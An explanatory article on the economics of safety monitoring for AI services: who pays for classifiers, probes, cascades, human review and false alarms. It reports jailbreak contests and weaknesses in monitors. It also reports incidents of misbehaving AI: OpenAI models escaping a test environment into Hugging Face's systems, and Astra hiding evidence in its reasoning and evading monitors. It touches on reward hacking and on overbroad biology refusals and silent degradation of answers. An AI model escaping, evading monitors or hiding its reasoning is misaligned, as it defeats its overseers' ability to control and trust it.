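# Who Pays for Safety Monitoring of AI Services, and How It Affects Competition Between Developers

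## What has to be paid for when an AI service is monitored?

In safety monitoring, the provider of an AI service checks for people misusing the model and for the model behaving in ways its developer did not intend, while customers are using it. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, and they run some form of monitoring for as long as the service is open. Monitoring takes computers and staff, can slow answers down, and sometimes turns away customers who meant no harm. The sum of these recurring costs is the service's safety overhead. Who bears it, and whether a careful developer falls behind its rivals as a result, depends a good deal on what kind of costs they are.

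### The path of one request

Most businesses reach a model through an API (application programming interface), a connection that lets their own software send requests to the model, and they pay by use. For example, an insurer's program might send a long claim file and ask for a summary. The text it sends is the prompt. Providers price text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, so a 2,250-word file comes to roughly 3,000 tokens and a 750-word summary to 1,000. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company, lists the autumn 2026 prices for its Claude models. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so the insurer's request costs 3.2 cents. The same request costs 1.6 cents on the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 and 8 cents on the more powerful Fable 5.1.

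Producing the summary is inference, which means running a trained model. The model generates one token at a time, and each token requires another run through the network on expensive chips. The serving cost is what the provider pays for this work before any monitoring, and most of it goes to computing.

An AI service can be monitored at four points. Anthropic has published an unusually full description of them because it released its Claude Opus 4 model under stricter rules in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the rules two purposes, which are making catastrophic misuse harder and preventing theft of the model's parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model. The only misuse the rules target is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

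The first check is on the customer's prompt, which is read by a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as allowed and dangerous. The classifiers in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) are themselves language models, so each check adds a small amount of inference to the main model's. The insurer's claim file passes this check. If it had contained a request for a nerve agent recipe, the service could have refused before the main model wrote anything.

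A second check follows the answer as the model produces it, because a prompt can look innocent and still be a jailbreak, a phrasing that gets a model around its safeguards. If the answer contains forbidden material, the classifier cuts it off. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), Kaj Sotala described asking Claude Opus how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. The reply stopped mid-sentence, just after the words "biological monitoring" and "enhanced". Sotala guessed that the story's genetically engineered characters had triggered the bioengineering filter. If so, it was a false alarm, meaning a harmless request that monitoring blocks, interrupts or reroutes.

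These two checks happen while the customer waits, which limits how large and slow the classifiers can be. Anthropic has described the computing they add as "moderate". Developers can reduce it with an activation probe, a tiny classifier that uses the main model's internal state instead of processing the text again, or with a monitoring cascade, which runs a light check on all traffic and heavier ones only on what the first check flags. But saving computing can weaken protection. The classifiers Anthropic deployed in 2025 were smaller than those it had tested in a public jailbreaking contest, and the company aimed for fewer false alarms with them. It acknowledged that the live system might therefore be easier to beat than the contest version.

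Long after the insurer's summary has been delivered, a third check can go over the stored traffic. Because nobody is waiting for an answer, the provider can use stronger classifiers, and Anthropic uses them to find jailbreaks that got through. Some business customers negotiate zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider keeps no copy of their prompts and answers, so this check can't be run on their traffic.

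Finally, people investigate the accounts the software has flagged. They have to work out whether a customer asking about toxins is a toxicologist or intends to poison someone, and then clear or close the account. Anthropic's public report describes this work only briefly. The policy behind it calls for enforcement against abusive users, logs where needed, and the ability to go to law enforcement when appropriate.

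Other developers had similar arrangements by August 2025, though they disclosed less. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI had published a reasonable outline of a plan based on classifiers, Google DeepMind used classifiers but gave almost no information about them, and xAI referred to "filters" without explaining the term. These safeguards depend on the developer running the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it on other machines, and easily switch the safeguards off.

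### The work behind the checks

A classifier soon becomes less effective unless people deliberately attack it and fix the weaknesses they find. Hiring or inviting people to make these attacks is called red-teaming. In Anthropic's public contest, 339 participants got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, and four of them got past on all eight, taking an average of 50 hours each. The company also pays outsiders a bounty of $1,500 to $26,000 for reporting a jailbreak that works across a whole field of dangerous questions. Anthropic calculates that the top payment works out to $520 an hour for a skilled attacker. It also pays contractors to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen API credentials. Some laboratories have good reasons to ask questions that the classifiers block, so staff vet these customers by hand before exempting them.

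Repairing a classifier can be quick and cheap. Anthropic reported that it could build a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, although deploying it sometimes took days. In a test on about 16,000 red-team prompts, retraining on variations of earlier attacks cut the success rate of later ones from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. It also raised false alarms on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Part of the burden of a quick repair therefore falls on biologists whose questions are refused, and doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

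### Costs that follow traffic and costs that do not

For competition between developers, what makes each of these bills grow matters more than the total.

| What the developer pays for | What makes the bill grow |
|---|---|
| Classifiers on prompts and answers | Every token of traffic |
| Later review of stored traffic | Traffic, and how much of it the developer chooses to review |
| Investigation of flagged accounts | The number of flags, and so partly the false-alarm rate |
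| Vetting of exempted customers | The number of applicants |
| Building and retraining classifiers | New models and new jailbreaks; hardly traffic |
| Red-teaming, bounties, outside intelligence, policy staff | New models and new threats; hardly traffic |

Suppose the work in the last two rows costs $25 million a quarter. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956 million, according to the company's amended filing for a stock market listing, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The work would take about 0.15 percent of that revenue, but half the revenue of a developer with sales of $50 million a quarter. A classifier that raises one developer's serving costs by 5 percent would raise the other's by about the same percentage, depending on what each pays for chips. Fixed costs therefore favour the large developer,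 while costs per request are closer to neutral.

Per-request and fixed costs also affect prices differently. The cost of answering and checking a request sets a minimum price, because a developer that charges less loses money on each sale. Fixed costs don't set a minimum price for each sale, but over time they determine which companies can afford to be in the market. Economists use the term pass-through for the share of a cost increase that customers end up paying.

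Any monitoring cost that customers do not pay reduces the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44 percent for the second quarter of 2026, before Anthropic had disclosed its finances. At that margin, 1.4 cents of the 3.2 cents charged for the insurer's request would be left. Spending an extra tenth of a cent on checking would lower the margin by about three percentage points, unless the price went up.

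Anthropic's filing does not establish its margin. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) compares $11.6 billion of second-quarter revenue with $5.6 billion of computing costs. Those costs include more than the work of answering customers, and Sacra warns against using the ratio to infer a margin of about half.

Even the per-request costs in the table vary with how much spare computing capacity a company has, which a single figure for the computing cost of monitoring does not show. Tully counted seven computing contracts worth $630 billion, and Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of them by value. It owes that money whether or not it uses the machines. When demand is low, running a classifier on chips the company must pay for anyway costs almost nothing extra. When demand exceeds capacity, the same classifier uses computing power that could have served a paying customer, or forces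 the company to rent more at short notice. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, and Rijo quotes its statement that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than what it gets under its multi-year contracts.

### Who can end up paying

The developer pays first, since it runs the checks and employs the staff. It also loses sales when it enforces its rules. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue over the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33.2 billion total. The estimate includes breaches of contract, so not all of it concerns safety, but it gives an idea of how much income strict enforcement could put at risk.

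A developer's investors cover whatever costs its customers do not, and their share varies between developers. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, citing press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts, puts the company's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Customers therefore covered 38 percent of OpenAI's spending, including its spending on monitoring. Anthropic's operations, by contrast, brought in more cash than they used over the first nine months of 2026. It reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, but its expenses included $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

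Many customers buy Claude from a cloud reseller such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A reseller that hosts the model may have to use some of its own computing capacity for the checks, or accept a smaller share of the revenue. Anthropic's policy requires the company to show how its models meet the stricter standard in a partner's environment, where the safeguards may differ. Anthropic keeps the details of those arrangements confidential.

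The business customer, here the insurer, may pay through the token price, through a separate charge for safety features, or by building its own filters, and it has to deal with false alarms. The end users are the insurer's claims handlers and policyholders. They wait longer for responses, and policyholders may also pay more for their insurance. People who subscribe directly to a chatbot are also end users, but they pay a flat fee. A Claude Pro subscriber pays $20 a month even if the classifiers become more expensive, at least until Anthropic changes the fee or the usage allowance.

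Finally, if nobody monitors a model and someone uses it to make a weapon or empty bank accounts, the harm falls on people who have no part in any of these contracts.

### Harm to people outside the contract

Economists call such a cost external because it falls on someone outside the transaction that causes it. A company that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on preventing it. Suppose the first $1 million a year of monitoring averts $20 million of expected harm, the second million averts another $8 million, the third $3 million and the fourth $500,000. Suppose also that the developer bears a fifth of any harm through damages, fines and lost customers. The first million then saves the developer $4 million and the second saves it $1.6 million, so it spends both. The third would save it only $600,000, so it stops at $2 million, even though the third million would avert $3 million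 of harm overall.

Liability law can narrow the gap by making the developer pay for more of the harm, but only up to what the developer and its insurers can pay. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that catastrophic liabilities could exceed the company's coverage. A company can also narrow the gap by binding itself to consider more than its shareholders' interests. The same filing describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. That gives directors a reason to pay for the third million, but it doesn't specify how much weight they should give to people outside the company.

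If three out of four people whom a careful developer turns away get the same help from a careless rival, the third million dollars it spends on monitoring averts $750,000 of harm instead of $3 million, and is no longer worth spending even for society. It becomes worth spending again if rivals screen their customers too. The large developers have reasoned similarly. In policies that Stein-Perlman quoted in August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each left room to adjust their safeguards in response to what other developers do, though OpenAI added that it would still stay more protective than the rival in question. Explaining the third version of its policy, Anthropic said it had expected that some of the strongest safeguards "would likely be difficult or impossible" for it to achieve alone, and had hoped that other companies or governments would come to require them too.

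## How much computing does monitoring use?

Whether rivals match a careful developer's safeguards depends partly on how much those safeguards cost to run. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures for the computing their safeguards use, ranging from about 5 percent to nearly 24 percent. Much of the spread comes from differences in what each company monitored and what total it used to calculate the percentage.

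### Anthropic's figures for chat

The earliest figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers*, which Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published in early 2025. The constitution is a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which a language model uses to generate training examples for the classifiers. One classifier checked the prompt and another checked the answer, and together they added 23.7 percent to the computing needed for inference. They also raised the refusal rate on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points. If PitchBook's estimate of Anthropic's margin is right, the insurer's request costs about 1.8 cents to serve, and classifiers like these would add about 0.4 cents.

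Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises inference costs by about 25 percent. Haiku is cheaper per token, but it has to process all the text that Sonnet does.

A year later, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a design with a 40-fold cut in computing and a refusal rate of 0.05 percent. The 40-fold cut is measured from an exchange classifier that the researchers had built first, not from the 2025 system. The exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt, because some answers look harmless on their own, and it used 50 percent more computing than a pair of separate classifiers. Compared with the researchers' own version of the older design, the cut is about 29-fold.

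| Design | Computing used (older design = 100) | Live requests refused | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Activation probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The newest design adds about 0.8 percent to inference, or 0.015 cents on the insurer's request, assuming the older design would still add 23.7 percent. This estimate is rough because the designs guarded different Claude models.

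Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent of 2025. Most of that drop must have come from something other than the new design, perhaps newer classifiers or different thresholds, because their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent of live requests. The two-stage cascade refused fewer requests than the design that replaced it.

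A monitor that uses less computing is an improvement only if it doesn't let more harmful content through. The researchers counted a jailbreak as serious if it got more than five of eight questions about weapons answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the newest design and found one serious jailbreak. At the rate they found them in the two-stage cascade, they would have found about two. These counts are too small to show that the newest design is stronger, but they give some assurance that it isn't much weaker.

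Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a higher figure the same month in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, putting the classifiers at close to 5 percent of total inference costs for some models. That would fit a service still running something like the two-stage cascade, which adds between 6 and 7 percent by the conversion above. The design that uses the least computing had only just finished a month of trials alongside the live service.

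### Checking most traffic lightly

Much of the saving comes from the monitoring cascade, with its light and heavy checks. Its cost is:

cost = c1 + e × c2

Suppose a light check uses 0.5 percent as much computing as the main model uses on the same text, and a heavy check uses 20 percent. If the light check runs on all traffic and passes 5 percent of it to the heavy check, monitoring uses 0.5% + 5% × 20% = 1.5% as much computing as the main model. Running the heavy check on everything would use 20 percent.

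A flag from the light check leads to a closer look rather than a refusal, so the developer can use a small, fairly crude model and set it to flag generously. Flagging too much traffic reduces the savings. If 30 percent of traffic goes on to the heavy check, the total in the example rises to 6.5 percent.

Anthropic's two-stage cascade ran a light check on all traffic and passed about a tenth of it to a heavy check, which used about three times as much computing for the same traffic. If running the heavy check on everything takes 1 unit of computing, the light check took 0.33 and the heavy check on the escalated traffic took 0.10, so the light check accounted for about 77 percent of the total. Cunningham and colleagues report that this system used 5.4 times less computing than the exchange classifier, but newer models and more efficient software had already cut the heavy check's computing by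 a factor of three. The cascade itself contributed a factor of only about 1.8. Because the light check had to read everything, Anthropic could have saved much more only if that check had used almost no computing.

In their earlier study, Cunningham and colleagues calculated the escalated share using only harmless prompts, because they assumed that harmful ones make up a negligible part of real traffic. If that assumption is right, almost all the computing is used to check customers who have done nothing wrong, and a developer lowers its bill mainly by recognising those customers sooner.

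### Reusing the main model's work

An activation probe is a light check that needs almost no extra computing, because it reuses the processing the main model already does to answer. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which represent information the model has extracted from the text so far. A probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score for how dangerous the exchange looks.

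Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difference with Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. They assume the 27-billion-parameter version has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, or about 188,000 numbers per token. A probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate monitor built on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, about 21,000 times as many as the probe. The main model performs 54 billion operations per token by the same rule. The separate monitor therefore adds about 15 percent to the computing, and the probe adds 0.0007 percent.

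In Anthropic's newest design, a probe scores every exchange as the model writes its answer. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores, giving the probe's slightly more weight. The probe itself uses almost no computing, so the system needs close to 5.5 percent of the computing required to run the Haiku classifier on everything, an 18-fold reduction. On recorded red-team conversations, the same arrangement had achieved a 100-fold reduction. The size of the reduction depends on how cautiously the developer sets the probe's threshold and on what customers ask about.

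Anthropic and Google DeepMind both run a probe first and send suspicious cases to a language model, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a newsletter that reviewed research from January 2026. Anthropic's probe uses activations from every layer and covers prompts and answers, while Google DeepMind's uses a single middle layer and covers only prompts. Google DeepMind's probe targets help with cyberattacks, which the newsletter describes as a harder problem than weapons questions.

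A monitor more complex than a probe can also reuse most of the main model's computation. Cunningham and colleagues copied a model's last layer and retrained only the copy as a classifier. It detected dangerous prompts slightly better than a separate model that used about 25 percent as much computing as the main one. Their best probes did about as well as a separate model that used 2 percent as much. Using either method as the light check in a cascade cut the computing needed more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. The attacks in these tests targeted other classifiers, and the researchers warned that attacks aimed directly at a probe might work better. The later red-teaming partly tested this, at least for a probe backed by a classifier.

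Only those who run a model can use a probe on it, because only they have the activations. A company that builds an application on someone else's API sees only the text. To run its own monitor, it has to pay for a separate model to read that text, even when its supplier is getting nearly the same check for almost nothing. A probe's weights are also specific to one model, so the developer has to train a new probe for each new model.

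### What a cheap check misses

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared probes with text monitors on answers from the same 32-billion-parameter model. The text monitors were more accurate overall. At one setting, the best probe and a text monitor built from a 7-billion-parameter model each caught 92.8 percent of the harmful answers, but the probe flagged 6.8 percent of the harmless ones and the text monitor flagged 0.2 percent.

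A service that refused everything the probe flagged would have 34 times as many false alarms. In a cascade, the same mistakes only add some computing. Assuming two operations per parameter, the text monitor uses about 22 percent as much computing as the main model. Running it only on the 6.8 percent of harmless answers that the probe flags would use about 1.5 percent as much.

The text monitor can't catch the 7.2 percent of harmful answers that the probe misses, because they would never reach it. An attacker who gets past the probe also avoids the text monitor, which is why Cunningham and colleagues warned that even a slightly weaker light check could help attackers significantly. A developer can lower the threshold to catch more harmful answers, but this raises e and the amount of computing used. Two developers who report the same overhead may have quite different levels of protection.

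### Cheap models cost relatively more to monitor

The cost of a separate monitor depends on its size and how much text it reads, not on how expensive the main model is. Suppose a monitor costs a tenth of a cent to read the insurer's claim file and summary, and Anthropic earns the same 44 percent margin on all its models.

| Model answering the request | Price | Approximate serving cost | Monitor as a share of serving cost |
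|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 8 cents | 4.5 cents | 2% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.2 cents | 1.8 cents | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 1.6 cents | 0.9 cents | 11% |
| A model at a tenth of Opus's price | 0.32 cents | 0.18 cents | 56% |

One model in Anthropic's study of low-compute monitors took about 25 percent as much computing to run as the largest model, and another took about 9 percent. If the first monitored the second, the monitoring would take nearly three times as much computing as the answers.

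Developers often monitor their cheaper models less closely, because less capable models can do less harm. Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards with Opus 4, then its most capable model, and OpenAI's newest monitoring rules start at a set level of capability. This doesn't help a developer whose model is both cheap and highly capable. If it can serve a model as dangerous as Opus for half the cost, the same monitor costs twice as much relative to serving the model. A company competing on price therefore has more to gain from leaving out the monitor.

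Probes reduce the effect because a smaller model has fewer activations to read, so its probe can be smaller too. The more compute-intensive check that follows the probe stays the same size unless the developer accepts a weaker one.

### OpenAI's 16 percent and 20 percent

OpenAI reports higher figures, but for a different kind of monitoring. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announces two open-weight safety models and describes Safety Reasoner, the internal OpenAI tool they came from. Safety Reasoner is a language model that receives a written policy and the content to be checked, then reasons about how the policy applies to the content. The model generates this reasoning token by token, so each check uses much more computing than scoring the content with a small classifier. In return, staff can change the policy by editing its text, without collecting thousands of new examples and retraining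 a model.

In some launches, up to 16 percent of total computing went to this safety reasoning. OpenAI often launches a product with strict policies and a lot of computing for checks, then adjusts the policies as it learns how people use the product, so overhead measured in the first weeks may be higher than later overhead. Some of the checking also used an unusual amount of computing, because the tool evaluated images and the output of the video generator Sora 2 step by step. For text about biology or self-harm, OpenAI used small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content for the tool to review.

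The second figure comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026. OpenAI estimated the overhead of its extended monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", and reported that the overhead varied substantially between kinds of training and testing. It had extended the monitoring and paused some training for two weeks after an incident in July, when OpenAI models undergoing a security test escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code.

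OpenAI's new rules covered internal training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. From August 7, they also covered every tool-using run of Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* cites a spokesperson as saying that the extra computing reflected internal research and that customers would not be billed for it.

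When Astra went on sale on September 3, OpenAI extended its internal monitoring to all tool-using work the model did for customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the customer system parallels the internal one and came "with significant compute cost", but it gives no percentage. The 20 percent figure for internal monitoring is therefore only a guide to how much computing it takes to monitor Astra's customers. Training runs and tests put models in situations that invite bad behaviour, so they may trigger the heavier checks more often than ordinary office work does.

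### Putting the figures on one scale

Monitoring's share of total computing is always smaller than the percentage it adds to the rest. If safety reasoning takes 16 of every 100 units of computing, the remaining work takes 84, and 16 divided by 84 is 19 percent. OpenAI's 16 percent of the total is therefore equivalent to an addition of 19 percent, which is closer to Anthropic's original 23.7 percent. Amodei's 5 percent of the total is equivalent to an addition of 5.3 percent.

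The 20 percent figure applies only to the work being monitored. If a company monitors a share q of its inference, monitoring increases its total inference by a fraction 0.2q. Monitoring a tenth of the work adds 2 percent, and monitoring half adds 10 percent. OpenAI did not say what q was, according to The Next Web.

| Date | Company and system | Published figure | Percentage of what | Added to the cost of the other work |
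|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Anthropic, first classifiers | 23.7% | The guarded model's inference | 23.7% |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, safety reasoning | Up to 16% | Total computing in some launches | Up to 19% |
| January 2026 | Anthropic, classifiers in service | Close to 5% | Total inference costs of some models | About 5.3% |
| January 2026 | Anthropic, probe and classifier | 3.5% | The older classifiers' computing | About 0.8%, if the older ones added 23.7% |
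| August 2026 | OpenAI, monitoring of tool use | About 20% | The inference being monitored | 0.2q of all inference |

Even on one scale, the figures can't be used to rank the two companies by how much they spend on safety. Anthropic's rows cover one group of dangers, chiefly weapons, and leave out any other monitoring the company runs. OpenAI's October figure is a maximum across different products, and its August figure concerns the company's own research. Amodei's figure also refers to costs, while the others refer to computing.

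To work out how much computing monitoring uses, an outsider would need a breakdown of each company's computing by type of work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every job's type, such as monitoring, and the chip-hours it used. Dean and Larsen designed the log to verify a slowdown in AI research, but auditors could also use it to calculate a company's safety overhead.

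### Why agents take more computing to watch

By January 2026, the computing Anthropic used to screen chat had fallen to a small fraction of its 2025 level. In August, OpenAI reported a figure of 20 percent, which was higher because its monitoring covered more, not because the technology had become less efficient. OpenAI was monitoring agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and it was looking for misbehaviour by the model as well as by its users.

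Screening chats for weapons takes little computing, largely because most conversations are clearly about something else. A probe can clear the insurer's claim file almost at once. With agents, a harmful step may look exactly like ordinary work. Whether deleting a folder is harmful depends on whether the user asked for it, and an agent may use a password it was given or one it found. A monitor therefore needs information about the task and the agent's earlier actions to identify harmful steps. For this reason, OpenAI's automated investigators examine the agent's full sequence of actions and any available reasoning.

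The record of what AI agents did can be very long. After the Hugging Face incident, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents involved. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments on a message board they had set up. METR's team used AI to read the material and spent roughly $400,000 on API credits, or about $300 per transcript if the whole sum is divided among them. This was a single investigation of a serious incident, and routine monitoring would cost far less per task. But it gives some idea of what it costs to find out what happened after a light check flags a problem.

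The amount of computing also depends on how often the monitor reads the record. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. A monitor that reads the finished record once processes 200,000 tokens. One that rereads the whole record after every step processes 10.1 million. Providers can avoid most of this repetition by caching, or storing the work already done on earlier text. Without caching, a developer that wants to be able to stop an agent midway pays much more than one that is willing to find problems afterwards.

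OpenAI's system is a cascade with more stages. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a response from staff. Each further stage adds its computing use, as a percentage of that used for the work it examines, multiplied by the share of work that reaches it. In a hypothetical example, the probes add 0.1 percent to the monitored agent's computing. A reviewer that uses 30 percent as much computing as the agent reads a fifth of the work, which adds 6 percent. An investigator that uses twice as much computing as the work it examines takes on 7 percent of the work, which adds another 14 percent. The total is about 20 percent, almost all of it from the later stages, so a system can use a lot of computing even if its probes use very little. In chat screening, c2 is usually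 well below 100 percent, because a small model can recognise a dangerous recipe. An investigator that has to follow a leading model's work may need to be about as capable as that model, and may take longer over the job.

The share of work being monitored, q, tends to grow. A company worried only about misuse can concentrate on dangerous topics and suspicious accounts. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* points out that a misaligned model with advanced hacking skills could cause harm even without a malicious user. Any task in which the model has tools may therefore need monitoring, including an insurer's claims processing if an agent handles it. For a model that customers use mainly as an agent, q could come close to 1.

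Better probes may again reduce the computing that monitoring uses. *Models know when they’re reward hacking*, published by the research company Goodfire in September 2026, describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model cheats at a task to get a high score. It also describes probes that detect the cheating in real time. If such probes can also reliably identify honest work, fewer tasks will need an investigator.

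A model's behaviour also affects the cost of monitoring it. In a simulation on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Fewer flags mean fewer investigations, so a developer that trains a better-behaved model recovers some of the expense by spending less on monitoring. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when researchers told it to try. Investigators that can learn less from the reasoning have to rely more on the record of actions, which is longer.

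## What do false alarms, interruptions and human review cost?

A developer can see the computing cost of its monitors on its own bills. Most of the other burdens fall on customers, such as when a biologist gets an answer from a weaker model, an agent stops halfway through a job, or a reply arrives a few seconds late. The developer also pays staff to investigate alerts, but computing figures don't include their wages.

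### The biology filter on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, it deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), if a classifier detected a biology task or a harmful answer, the system passed the request to Opus 5, a capable model with less skill in biology. Anthropic calls this a fallback, and Fortune (2026) reported that users saw a notice when it happened.

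A false alarm does less harm when it triggers a fallback than when it triggers a refusal. Someone who asks what a blood test means still gets an answer, probably a good one. Someone designing a drug loses more, because Fable's extra ability in biology may be why they paid for it.

Anthropic's tests had shown that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and that it could significantly help someone trying to build a biological weapon. Dangerous and useful requests in this field can look almost the same. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic didn't yet have a classifier that could tell such requests apart well, and it said that waiting for one would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. It released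 the model with a crude filter instead. Programmers and lawyers got Fable sooner and Anthropic could start selling it sooner, but people with harmless biology questions had to put up with false alarms.

On August 7, Anthropic replaced the filter with a narrower one. Staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment on the changes, and retrained the classifier. In testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly reach Fable, and doctors get more help with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Anthropic says Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

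The 85 percent fall gives an idea of how crude the first filter was. Of every 100 requests it diverted in the tests, Anthropic was willing to let Fable answer about 85 two months later. Not all of the other 15 are mistakes, since they include the research questions that Anthropic still means to divert. But we can't tell from the fall alone how many customers the filter affected. It could mean a drop from 2 percent of all requests to 0.3 percent, or from 0.2 percent to 0.03 percent.

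According to Fortune, Fable also launched with a restriction that deliberately weakened its help with some AI development work without notifying users. Anthropic estimated that this would affect roughly 0.03 percent of traffic. A biologist who sees a fallback notice can complain or take the question elsewhere, but a programmer who isn't told that an answer was weakened may spend days building on it and won't know to report a false alarm.

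### What a wrongly blocked request is worth

In an illustrative example, a provider answers a million requests at $0.05 each, earning $50,000 and spending $25,000 to serve them. Monitoring adds 5 percent to the serving cost, or $1,250. The monitor wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the requests, and each of those 5,000 answers would have been worth $1 to the customer. Customers therefore lose $5,000, four times the monitor's computing cost. Even if the provider doesn't charge for blocked requests, it loses only $125 of margin.

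Now suppose a more precise monitor catches just as much harmful content and wrongly blocks only 0.1 percent of requests, but uses twice as much computing.

| | Crude monitor | Precise monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, paid by the provider | $1,250 | $2,500 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Loss to customers at $1 each | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $6,250 | $3,500 |

A provider that looks only at its computing bill chooses the crude monitor, which saves the provider $1,250 but costs its customers an extra $4,000. The precise monitor is better overall if a blocked answer is worth more than about 31 cents (the extra $1,250 divided by the 4,000 false alarms it prevents).

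The result changes if flagged requests are rerouted to a weaker model. If that model's answers are worth 80 cents each, a false alarm costs the customer only 20 cents. The crude monitor then costs $2,250 in total and the precise one $2,700. A good fallback model can therefore make a crude monitor reasonable for a while, at least for customers whose questions it can handle.

Customers who run into too many false alarms may leave, and the provider then bears part of their loss. But the provider earns only 2.5 cents per request, so each false alarm would have to lose it 12 or 13 requests, including the blocked one, before the precise monitor paid for itself. Anthropic spent several weeks narrowing its biology filter, so it evidently considered more than the cost of computing. It also calls biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good, so it has a particular reason to want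 biologists as customers.

The average false-alarm rate doesn't show how unevenly false alarms are spread across groups of users. If the 5,000 blocked requests in the example all come from a group that sends 1 percent of the traffic, half of that group's requests fail, but the provider still sees a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent.

### Stricter safeguards on GPT-6 Astra

Tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show the same trade-off between catching harmful requests and letting harmless ones through. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, sent both kinds of biology request to the model with its safeguards on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7 percent of the harmless requests, up from 1 percent.

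OpenAI's own biology test, which left out the external filters, showed a smaller rise in wrongful refusals, from 1.1 to 2.2 percent. Both tests used selected questions, so neither shows how often ordinary customers are wrongly refused. Across a wider range of sensitive topics, OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests, so customers who never ask about biology may have noticed fewer wrongful refusals.

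People who defend computer systems face a larger restriction. They often need a working demonstration of a security flaw to confirm that it is real and decide how urgently to fix it, but an attacker could use the same demonstration. Astra completed 2.4 percent of OpenAI's test tasks of this kind with its standard safeguards and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue, a version of the service for vetted defenders. For simulated attacks on a defender's own systems, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 percent.

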